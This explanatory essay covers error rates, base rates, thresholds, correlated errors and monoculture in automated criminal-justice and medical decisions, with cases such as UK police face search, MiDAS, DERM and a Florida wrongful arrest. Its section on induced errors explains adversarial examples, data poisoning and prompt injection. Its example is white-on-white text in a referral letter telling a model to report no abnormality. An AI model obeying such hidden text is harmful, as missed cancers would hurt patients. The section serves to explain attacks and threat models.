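# Errors and adversarial attacks in automated decisions about criminal guilt and medical diagnosis

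## Automated decisions about guilt and illness: the terms needed

Police forces, courts, benefit agencies and hospitals use software to help settle questions about individual people, such as whether the man in doorbell footage is the man in an old custody photograph, or whether a mole is cancer. Some of this software follows rules that officials wrote down. Much of the newer software uses machine learning, in which developers fit a statistical model to a large set of past examples and then apply it to new cases. All of it makes mistakes. Is it acceptable to use a model that is right 95% of the time to help decide whether somebody is guilty or has cancer? Does the answer change if other people can choose when the model is wrong?

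Neither question has an answer until someone specifies what the 95% is a percentage of, and how much "help" the model gives.

### Deciding, recommending and producing a lead

A system decides alone when its output takes effect on a person before anyone has looked at the case. It recommends when it proposes an answer and someone with authority over the case decides. It produces a lead when an investigator or doctor uses its output only to decide where to look, and nobody may act on it without further evidence. The role depends on the rules for using the software, so the same program can recommend in one hospital and decide alone in another.

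British police use face search to produce leads. An officer compares a picture of an unknown person, from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam or social media, with about 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the country. A UK government *Summary* (2025) of tests on the search software reports around 25,000 searches a month. The software, from Cognitec, returns possible matches, and a trained operator compares the faces by eye. If the operator confirms a match, an investigating officer reviews it again and has to look for corroboration before acting on it. Police treat the result as intelligence, which can guide an investigation but is not evidence.

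After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail. In dozens of jurisdictions, the judge has a score from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a pretrial risk assessment. According to *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the PSA uses nine factors to predict failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The PSA does not assess whether the accused committed the crime in question. Each jurisdiction is supposed to draw up its own table for turning scores into recommended conditions of release. The judge usually also knows the facts of the case and the strength of the evidence, and may hear from both sides. APPR stresses that the final decision always lies with the judge, and Utah State Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*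 likewise says that judges in Utah need not follow the recommendation.

From about 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency ran the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided on its own whether claimants had committed fraud. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) traces the system to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis, when the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion and the state's auditor had found that it was failing to collect fraud penalties. According to the judge in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, MiDAS compared what employers had paid with what claimants said they were entitled to. When it found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, made a finding of fraud, issued the notice and began to collect the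 money, if necessary from tax refunds and wages. A claimant who did not reply within 10 days (14 for those who dealt with the agency on paper) was found to have committed fraud by default. A consulting firm had suggested that the software should only propose decisions for an examiner to review, but the agency automated the finding itself. It switched that function off in August 2015, and Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

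The court remarked that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed logic trees (fixed if-then rules) that the agency had supplied. Staff could also make the findings by applying the same trees. This blurs the category of automated decisions a little, because an official who has to apply a rule that dictates the outcome takes part in the decision but adds little judgment to it.

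An image classifier for cancer can both flag lesions for a specialist and rule cancer out. DERM, from the London company Skin Analytics, sorts photographs of skin lesions that a primary care doctor has referred as possible cancers. Staff take the photographs with a magnifying lens on a smartphone. NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments and devices, describes the next steps in *AI skin cancer detection system gets green light for conditional NHS use*. If DERM classes a lesion as cancerous or pre-cancerous, a dermatologist reviews the case, including any false alarms, and decides what to do. If DERM classes it as benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with written advice, possibly without a professional checking the result first, so a cancer that DERM misses may not reach a specialist.

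Hospitals choose which of the two arrangements to use. Under NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*, a hospital can move to autonomous use once it is confident in its own handling of the system, though patients with black or brown skin should still get a second read by a human. Stanciuc (2026), in *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone*, reported that 25 English hospital trusts were already using DERM by October, and that all 18 in the South East would be using it from that autumn and could choose to discharge patients whom no dermatologist had seen.

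General language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no single medical task, so clinics have had to devise a role for them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Each time a clinician finishes typing in an important field of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the record so far to OpenAI's model GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider. Green means no concerns, yellow means there is advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red triggers a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. AI Consult only makes recommendations, because the clinician makes the decision even after a red alert.

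OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians* assigns the same role to a product for American clinicians, who remain responsible for all care decisions. The company's consumer product, ChatGPT Health, replies to users without a clinician's involvement. AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, quotes OpenAI's statement that the product is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", but people who describe their symptoms to it may still use its replies in that way. Medicine is also moving gradually towards systems that decide alone. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes a programme in which AI will examine patients and prescribe medication without direct human oversight, for one year and only for mild-to-moderate acne.

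These are the official roles, but a person who is free to overrule the software may seldom do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. Where this bias is strong, a recommendation or even a lead can work much like a decision.

### Counting errors

According to NICE, about 6% of the patients whom British doctors refer urgently for suspected skin cancer turn out to have it. Of 1,000 such patients, about 60 have skin cancer and about 940 do not. Suppose a hypothetical classifier (not DERM) gives the right answer for 95% of the people in each group.

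| | Skin cancer | No skin cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output "cancer" | 57 true positives | 47 false positives | 104 |
| Model output "benign" | 3 false negatives | 893 true negatives | 896 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a yes from the system when the correct answer is no. In this example, 47 people with harmless moles received false positives. In a criminal matter, a false positive would be a match to, or an accusation against, an innocent person. A false negative is a no when the correct answer is yes, such as the three missed cancers or a face search that fails to return the culprit.

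Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 57/60, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 893/940, also 95%. The average error rate is the share of wrong outputs over a whole test set meant to resemble ordinary use, here (47 + 3)/1,000, or 5%.

The figures match this closely only because of the numbers chosen for the example. A model that missed 18 of the 60 cancers and raised 32 false alarms would also be wrong 50 times in 1,000, and so "right 95% of the time", but its sensitivity would be 70%.

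The base rate is the proportion of people the system examines who have the condition or are guilty. In the table it is 6%. It depends on the group examined, so if the same clinic photographed a mole on everyone who walked past, the base rate would be far lower, even with the same software. In a search of 19 million custody images, at most a handful can show the person in the footage, and there may be none.

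Most classifiers produce a score, and somebody has to choose the decision threshold, the score above which the output leads to action. Lowering the threshold for the imaginary classifier might catch two of the three missed cancers and add a hundred false positives. Raising it would do the reverse. Language models often give no numerical score, but somebody still has to decide which outputs lead to action. According to Korom and colleagues, staff at Penda set the threshold for a red alert mostly through the wording of the model's instructions and the examples in them. Missing vital signs had to trigger a red alert. Staff made the threshold more lenient for gaps in the patient's history, because early versions raised so many red alerts that acting on all of them would have meant changing how the clinics took histories.

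A face search returns a list of candidates rather than a yes or no about one person, so it needs one more measure, the false positive identification rate. This is how often a search for someone who is not in the database still returns a candidate above the threshold.

All these measures assume that someone can establish the truth about the right question. Doctors can usually find out whether a mole is cancerous, but fraud is harder to establish because it depends on what the claimant intended. A Michigan claimant who misreported earnings by mistake had been overpaid but had not committed fraud. The court noted that MiDAS had no programming that could tell such mistakes from fraud, and on certain multiple-choice answers it found intentional fraud even if the claimant had indicated that the false information was unintentional. MiDAS could therefore be right that such a person had been overpaid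 and still produce a false positive for fraud.

### Errors that someone causes

The 50 wrong answers in the table are accidental errors. Nobody intended them or chose which patients they would affect. An induced error is a wrong answer that someone causes on purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction. It catalogues attacks and leaves out flaws, such as inaccuracy, that cause failures without an adversary. Inducing an error does not always require technical skill. A dishonest claimant who had learned which answers on the Michigan questionnaire led to a finding of fraud could have ticked others.

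An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, sometimes very slightly, so that a machine learning model gives a wrong output. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues, in a 2019 paper in *Science* quoted by Harvard Law School, describe "a small, carefully designed change" to the input that completely alters the output, so that the system reaches a plainly wrong conclusion with high confidence. Noise, such as a hair across the lens or grain from a poor camera, also changes the picture, but in no particular direction, whereas an attacker searches among very many possible changes for one that pushes the model over its threshold. A rare case, such as an unusual tumour or a photograph from a new type of camera, is an unaltered input that the model gets wrong because its training data included few like it. A biased training set is one whose examples represent some people poorly,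 and a model built from it tends to err more often for those people, whether or not anyone wishes them harm.

A model has adversarial fragility if it is accurate on ordinary inputs and fails on slightly altered ones. The average error rate does not measure this, because a test set that resembles ordinary use contains no altered inputs.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internal parameters, which are the numbers fixed by training. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know them and has to work from outside, for instance by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. Some attackers target the training data instead of the input. Vassilev and colleagues' glossary defines data poisoning as an attack by someone who controls part of the training data. It is the deliberate counterpart of an accidentally biased training set.

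Prompt injection is an attack on a language model in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, and the model follows them. It works because the model receives the instructions from a clinic's software and the documents it has to read as one stretch of text, and can fail to tell them apart. For example, an attacker might add an instruction to report no abnormality to a referral letter, in white type on a white background. A doctor who opened the letter would not see the instruction.

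### Threat models and assurance

The question of whether a system is "secure" is too vague to be useful, because the answer depends on the attacker. A threat model is a description of who might attack, what they can change and what they want. Vassilev and colleagues similarly classify attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, as well as by the type of system and the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs.

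One threat model for the British face search would be a suspect who wants the search to miss him, can alter his appearance on camera, and knows nothing of the software's parameters. Another would be someone who gives the police a doctored phone clip, hoping the search will return an innocent man. The suspect wants a false negative and the forger wants a false positive, and a safeguard against one may not stop the other. The plausible attackers are different for DERM because healthcare staff take the photographs. A stranger would need access to the images between the camera and the model, which an employee might already have.

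Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the worst change the threat model allows. In the earlier example, the imaginary classifier was right about 950 of 1,000 patients. If an attacker who could make faint changes to any photograph could make 600 of those 950 answers wrong, robust accuracy against that attacker would be 350 in 1,000, or 35%. The average error rate would still be 5%. Against an attacker with no access to the photographs, robust accuracy would be 95%, so a robust accuracy figure means little without its threat model.

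Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often set it out in a structured document called a safety case. The evidence needed depends on the use as well as the software. NICE recommended using DERM for three years on condition that the health service gathers more evidence during that time, and it allowed use with or without a professional's review of benign results. If a professional reviews those results, the evidence has to cover the model and the reviewer together; otherwise, it has to show how many cancers the model alone would classify as benign. If people might tamper with the images in the stated use, the evidence also has to cover altered images.

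## What an error rate means for one person and for a population

An average error rate counts a needless recall for more tests and a missed cancer equally, although most patients would much rather have the needless recall. Likewise, most people think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. To decide whether a system's output justifies an action, one has to judge how bad each kind of error is and estimate how often each will happen among the people the system examines.

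### The probability at which to act

Let p be the probability that a person has cancer, or is guilty, given everything known so far. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative, in any common unit. A doctor who recalls the patient, or a court that convicts, is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is wrong with probability p and has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is the cheaper choice when (1 − p) × C_FP is smaller than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

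p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold for a decision depends only on how many times worse one error is than the other. In the 1760s the English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 0.91. American state courts have used various other ratios. A ratio of five would lower the threshold to about 0.83, and a ratio of 100 would raise it to about 0.99. In cancer screening, a false negative is usually the worse error. If a missed cancer is fifty times as bad as a needless recall, the threshold for recalling a patient is a cancer probability of 1/51, or about 0.02.

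Medicine has a version of this rule, the threshold model of Pauker and Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* explains that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above the point at which treating and not treating have the same expected utility. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives this threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. The two formulas are equivalent because a patient whose disease goes untreated loses B and a healthy patient who is treated suffers H.

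Radiologists already use a threshold close to 1/51, though for biopsies rather than recalls. Under BI-RADS, the scheme they use to classify breast findings, a finding with at most a 2% chance of being malignant generally leads to another scan some months later, and one with a higher chance leads to a biopsy, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. Nobody seems to have set the 2% threshold by explicitly weighing the harm of each kind of error. *What Is the Optimal Threshold at Which to Recommend Breast Biopsy?* traces it to studies that identified certain kinds of finding as low-risk, and adds that little is known about the best threshold and that patients differ in the risk they will tolerate. About 75% of American breast biopsies find nothing malignant; if the same share of criminal convictions were wrong, courts would be convicting three innocent people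 for every guilty one.

The threshold also depends on the action. If a detective uses a face search only to decide whose alibi to check, a false positive wastes some hours of police time and leads to an unpleasant conversation, so even a 5% chance that the match is correct may be worth pursuing. Arresting someone on the same 5% chance would be indefensible. The formula takes the harm from each kind of error as given, so it cannot settle the moral dispute over whether anyone may trade one person's wrongful conviction against other people's gains.

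### Ten thousand mammograms

Suppose a program with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97% reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have breast cancer. It finds 48 of the cancers and misses 12. It also flags about 298, or 3%, of the 9,940 women without cancer. The clinic recalls all 346 flagged women, and 48 of them, or 14%, have cancer.

The program classifies 9,690 of the 10,000 women correctly, an accuracy of 96.9%. A program that always outputs "no cancer" would classify 9,940 correctly, an accuracy of 99.4%. The table compares both programs with recalling everyone. Its last column counts each missed cancer as equal to 50 needless recalls.

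| Policy | Cancers missed | Needless recalls | Accuracy | Total cost, in needless recalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the program | 12 | 298 | 96.9% | 898 |
| Recall nobody | 60 | 0 | 99.4% | 3,000 |
| Recall everyone | 0 | 9,940 | 0.6% | 9,940 |

Recalling nobody, the most accurate policy, results in more than three times as much weighted harm as following the program. The ratio of 50 is debatable, but following the program results in less harm at any ratio above about six.

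In real screening too, a change that lowers accuracy can reduce the total harm from errors. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 screens, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's results. The first radiologist's recalls found 616 cancers. The second radiologist's additional recalls found 82 more but also brought in 530 more women who did not have cancer, so adding the second reader lowered overall accuracy. However, 13% of the additional women recalled had cancer. If missing a cancer is 50 times as harmful as recalling a woman without cancer, recall is justified when the chance of cancer is above about 2%, so by that standard the second reading was well worth having.

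The 14% in the worked example depends heavily on the base rate. A flag from this program multiplies the odds of cancer by the likelihood ratio, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.80/0.03 or about 27. For one of these women, the odds of cancer are 60 to 9,940, or about 1 to 166, before the mammogram and about 1 to 6 after a flag. The next table shows the same calculation for groups with other base rates.

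| Share of the group with the condition | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|
| 0.06% | 1.6% |
| 0.6% | 14% |
| 6% | 63% |
| 30% | 92% |

At a base rate of 0.06%, as in a much younger group, a flagged woman's chance of having the disease would still be below the 2% threshold, and the clinic would do better not to screen. The arithmetic is the same for accusations. If a benefit agency had an equally accurate fraud detector and 6% of claims were fraudulent, 37% of the people it accused would be innocent. The detector's result alone would meet a threshold of 0.91 only if more than a quarter of all claims were fraudulent.

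Real programmes can do better than the invented one. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim results from MASAI, a randomized Swedish trial of AI-supported mammography. The AI-supported screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and had a recall rate of 2.2%, so slightly more than a quarter of the recalled women had cancer.

### Comparing two faces and searching millions

When border officers compare a traveller's face with a passport photograph, the software makes one comparison. Its false match rate (FMR) is how often photographs of two different people score above the threshold. A police search makes one comparison for every picture in the database, and each is another chance of a false match. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the usual formula for the false positive identification rate (FPIR) in a database of N pictures:

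FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

When the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is small, it is roughly the number of images searched multiplied by the false match rate (FMR). An FMR of one in a million would be more than adequate at the border. But at that rate, a search of Britain's 19 million custody images for someone who is not among them would return 19 innocent people on average, and almost always at least one. Getting the FPIR down to 1% would require an FMR of about one in 1.9 billion. A police force can lower the FMR by raising the match threshold, but it will then miss more of the culprits who are in the database.

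Most search algorithms make these separate comparisons, but NIST notes that a significant minority do not. Some adjust their scores so that the FPIR stays constant as the database grows. For those algorithms, the FPIR can only be found by measurement, and measured rates differ widely between products and between groups of people.

The composition of the database also affects the risk of a false match. Suppose, as in one of NIST's special cases, that false matches happen only between people of the same demographic group and are equally common in every group, say one in ten million comparisons. A database holds 900,000 people from group A and 100,000 from group B. A search for someone from group A who is not in the database will return an innocent person about 9% of the time, compared with about 1% for group B, even though the software is equally accurate for both groups. In a custody database,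 the group with more pictures is the one police have arrested more often.

Investigators can also search with the threshold set to zero. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) calls this "investigation", and calls a search with a higher threshold "identification". In an investigation, the software returns the most similar faces in the database even if none is a close match, so a search for a culprit who isn't in the database always produces innocent candidates.

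### What a "93% match" means

In 2024, police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO after AI facial recognition* (2026) reports that a face search had picked out his photograph with what police described as a 93% match. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

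ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) argues that a score of 93% does not mean a 93% probability that the candidate is the suspect. This is correct. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, called a template, and the score measures how close two templates are. ROC, a company that sells the technology, warns in its *Face Recognition Dictionary* (2018) that nobody can interpret a score without knowing the underlying distribution, which is different for every vendor. The scale is also arbitrary. In a slide by NIST's Grother, the system compares a score of 3.142 with its threshold.

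To turn a score into a probability, an investigator would need to know how often strangers score that high, how often two pictures of the same person do, how many pictures the software searched, and how likely the culprit was to be among them. An officer would see the same "93%" whatever those figures were, but the probability that the candidate is the culprit could vary widely. The Florida database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, according to the complaint. Suppose, for illustration, that there was an even chance that the culprit was in it, and that the culprit's picture, if there, would score 93 or more nine times in ten. If one pair of strangers in a million scores that high, the search will return 38.5 innocent people on average, and about 1% of all candidates with such scores will be the culprit. If one pair in a billion does, the figure is 92%. At that same rate,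 but with a one-in-twenty chance that the culprit was in the database, it is 54%.

These figures apply when the police know nothing else about the candidate. Other evidence can change the probability a lot. According to the complaint, the suspect was said to be a regular customer at the restaurant, which is unlikely for someone who lives 300 miles away, and a search of licence plate records did not show Dillon's vehicles in the county around that date.

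The police did seek a second opinion by showing a restaurant employee a set of photographs that included Dillon's. The employee picked Dillon, which the complaint calls "the same algorithmic error surfacing twice". The strength of a witness's choice as evidence is the ratio between the chance of that choice if the suspect is guilty and the chance of it if the suspect is innocent. Usually an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in the line-up do. But a face search selects a suspect for resembling the culprit, so a witness may choose an innocent suspect almost as readily as a guilty one. The ratio is then close to one, and the choice adds almost no evidence of guilt.

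### Second opinions that fail on the same cases

How much a second opinion helps depends on how often it is wrong in the same cases as the first. Two readers who each miss 5% of cancers will each miss 500 among 10,000 women who have cancer. If their misses are independent, 0.05 × 0.05 × 10,000 = 25 of these cancers will be missed by both. If the two readers are the same model run twice on the same images, both will miss the same 500. When each reader misses a share m of cancers, the share that both miss is m² + r × m(1 − m), where r is the correlation between their misses. A modest correlation of 0.3 gives 168 joint misses, nearly seven times as many as if the misses were independent.

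Human readers' errors are far from independent. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, single readers had an average sensitivity of 63.9%. If two such readers erred independently, together they would catch 87% of cancers, but pairs of radiologists who discussed their disagreements caught 68.6%. Discussion could explain part of the shortfall, because a reader can be persuaded to drop a correct finding, but that happened with only one of the cancers.

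A machine and a radiologist may differ more than two radiologists do, but they still miss many of the same cancers. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* is a retrospective study of 454 breast cancer survivors who developed cancer in the other breast. AI software missed 183 of the cancers on the mammograms and radiologists missed 211. If these misses had been independent, both would have missed about 85 of the same cancers. They both missed 145, a correlation of about 0.54. The software found 66 cancers that the radiologists had missed, so it was a useful second reader, but much less useful than its sensitivity alone would suggest. Some of the 145 may have been invisible on any mammogram, since doctors found many of these cancers by ultrasound or other means.

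AI and human readers can also make different kinds of misses. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* examined 26 cancers that either the AI or the humans caught, but not both. The median size was 9 mm for those the AI missed and 21 mm for those the humans missed.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) want hospitals to measure this overlap on their own patients before they adopt a language model as a check on clinicians. In their hypothetical example of 1,000 cases, clinicians are wrong in 9.5% and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but both are wrong in 1.5%. They suggest rejecting a tool if its joint error rate with clinicians exceeds, for instance, 1.2 times the rate expected from independent errors. Such an audit needs many cases. At these error rates, a model whose errors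 were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000, and few hospitals could establish the right answer for that many patients.

The same paper describes a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson tested 27 independently written versions of a program a million times each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, probably because some inputs are harder for everyone. Errors can also stop being independent when the two readers see each other's work. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues cite, a language model gave all the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of 58 sampled cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

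Buying models from several suppliers does not guarantee that their errors will be independent. In *Different Models, Shared Failures*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested models that outline polyps, brain tumours and other structures in medical images. The models were built on 11 publicly available encoders, the ready-made components that turn an image into numbers. Models that shared an encoder did well and badly on nearly the same images. Groups of four models with four different encoders were more independent, but on average they still failed together so often that they were equivalent to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent models, depending on the task.

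Language models often give the same wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even those from different companies, which means that they make fewer errors but a larger share of those errors coincide.

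The same pattern appears in law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of the questions at least one model was right. The test measured legal knowledge, not judgments of guilt. Even so, a court or law firm would be wrong to treat agreement among several chatbots as confirmation.

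It is unclear how much of this overlap is specific to the models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and adjusted for some questions being harder than others. Most of the excess agreement vanished, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But they showed that this adjustment can hide a real problem. If all the models in a sample share a weakness, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, these did not seem correlated at all, but the correlation appeared as they added models from other companies. Choi and colleagues similarly adjusted for difficult images, and the extra correlation between models with a shared encoder did not shrink.

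When two systems miss the same cancer, the cause makes no difference to the patient, but it affects what the hospital should do. A system from a different supplier can help if components shared by the two systems caused the error, but detecting a tumour that doesn't show on mammograms requires a different kind of scan.

### Many institutions, one model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many institutions use the same model, or models that share components. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan analyzed it formally in 2021. The concern is that the same people will get the wrong answer wherever they go, a result known as outcome homogenization. A patient whose melanoma is classified as benign by one clinic's software can normally go elsewhere, but that is little use if the next clinic runs the same software.

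Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, looked for shared failures in commercial systems that recognize spoken commands, facial expressions and the sentiment of texts. On all eleven datasets, the three competing products failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Improvements to individual products did little to reduce these shared failures. When one product improved, only 10% of its newly correct answers were on cases that both other products got wrong, though such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on.

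The researchers then examined 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two well-known models and two dermatologists had classified as benign or malignant. The dermatologists' errors coincided even more than the models' did, so replacing human readers with varied software could reduce the overlap. But the models' joint errors varied by skin tone. They were 8.2 percentage points more common on the darkest skin than they would be if the models erred independently, and 1.5 points less common on the lightest. The dermatologists' joint errors did not differ significantly by skin tone. Because the comparison included only two models and two dermatologists, it justifies checking other systems but not drawing general conclusions.

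Raghavan has since become one of the sceptics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the best-known objection to a shared algorithm, that it shuts more people out, fails in hiring. If 90 firms each fill one post from the same 100 candidates, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. A single algorithm may also be easier to check for discrimination. They find it a stronger objection that a monoculture loses the information in varied judgments. A single system that combined many algorithms could recover that information, if anyone can build one in practice.

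Hedden and Raghavan's main argument does not carry over to diagnosis or guilt, because there is no fixed number of cancers to find or of people to accuse. They accept that when each candidate only has to pass a fixed threshold, more will succeed under a variety of algorithms. This helps a patient with cancer, since one correct "yes" from any clinic can lead to treatment, but it hurts an innocent suspect. Suppose five police forces each run a search that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people. If the five systems err independently, at least one force will flag 4.9% of innocent people. If all five use the same system and the same pictures, only 1% will be flagged, but all five forces will flag them, and each may take the others' results as confirmation. A shared system also lets an attacker who finds one weakness exploit it at every institution that uses the system.

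There is much less evidence on monoculture in criminal justice than in medicine. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) argues that if many courts relied on one system for risk assessment or sentencing, they could all overlook the same extenuating circumstances, but it offers no measurements.

The newest theoretical work, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), examines whether developers with only one dataset can still produce models that fail separately. Training usually involves random choices. If a patient's result depends mostly on those choices, developers can train several models on the same data, with fresh random choices for each. For a class of training methods defined in the paper, the chance that every model fails on that patient then shrinks exponentially with the number of models. Alternatively, developers can split the data and train each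 model on its own part. If each model has a 10% chance of getting the patient wrong, three such models have a 0.1% chance of all doing so, but the developers need three times as much data to keep each model as good as before.

Retraining and splitting don't help if the data include nobody like the patient. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare form of a disease. A random dataset of 1,000 patients has a 37% chance of including nobody with that form, and a dataset of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance. If nobody with that form is included, every model trained on the dataset may miss it, even if the models' average accuracy is high.

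## Arguments over whether a low average error rate is enough

Suppose the radiologists in a region miss 20 of every 100 breast cancers, and a program that raises no more false alarms misses 15. If 1,000 women there have a detectable cancer each year, a health service that turns the program down will miss 50 cancers that it could have found. On this argument, the software only has to be better than whatever would otherwise make the decision, and people who reject it because it makes mistakes are choosing a process that makes more.

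The women harmed when a hospital chooses not to buy the software are also hard to identify, because a patient whose cancer was missed by a radiologist will rarely find out that the software would have caught it. If the software misses a cancer, the patient can blame the software.

### Judges and software on bail

The argument needs a fair comparison between software and people. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, attempted one for pretrial release in New York City. Judges there have to predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court, a task that Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call intrinsically hard even for people with long experience. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on past cases and simulated letting it decide instead. In the simulation, crime,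 which the headline figures measure by failures to appear, fell by up to 24.7% with the same share of defendants in jail. Alternatively, the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime.

Courts record what released defendants did, but nobody knows what the jailed ones would have done if released. A judge may have jailed someone because of something missing from the file, such as a threat muttered in the courtroom, so a jailed defendant may be riskier than a released one whose file looks the same. A model that learned only from released defendants would underestimate the risk of releasing the jailed ones.

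The researchers partly avoided this problem because New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release more people than others. In an invented example, two judges each have 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 fail to appear, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 15 fail to appear. The model then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to be hypothetically jailed. All ten were in fact released, so the court knows whether they appeared. If six did not, the model's 80 releases would include 12 failures to appear, compared with the strict judge's 15 at the same jailing rate.

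This method can test a model that jails people in addition to those the judge jailed, but not one that frees any of them, because how they would have behaved if released is unknown. Cutting the number in jail by 41.9% means freeing many of them, so that figure depends on an estimate of their behaviour.

Judges may also have aims that the model leaves out, such as preventing violence or avoiding racial inequity, so a decision that looks like a bad prediction may be good by another standard. Kleinberg and colleagues answer that every category of crime fell in their simulations, including violent crime, and that these gains could be achieved while reducing racial disparities.

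Later work supports the claim that judges err, though not that all of them do. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct. The advantage of software also varies with the product and the test. *Psychological AI* points out that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts have consulted for more than a million defendants, predicts no better than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment behind that finding in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, and people and algorithms again performed about equally. But algorithms predicted better in three other datasets, and the gap was especially wide when participants did not get immediate feedback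 on their predictions, which judges seldom get either.

All of this concerns predictions, which later events confirm or refute. A comparable study of guilt would need a list of who was really guilty, compiled independently of the courts, and no such list exists. The evidence for the comparative argument is therefore much better for bail and cancer than for verdicts.

### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

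Many of the most accurate medical models cannot explain their answers. Developers know how they trained a model, but not why it gave one scan a higher score than another. Critics argue that a doctor who relies on such a system gives up the professional duty to justify a recommendation.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the demand for explanations rests on a mistaken view of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't certain why lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because, in theory, removing more tissue made cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of clinical trials to show that the theory was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler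 but less accurate models would lead to deaths.

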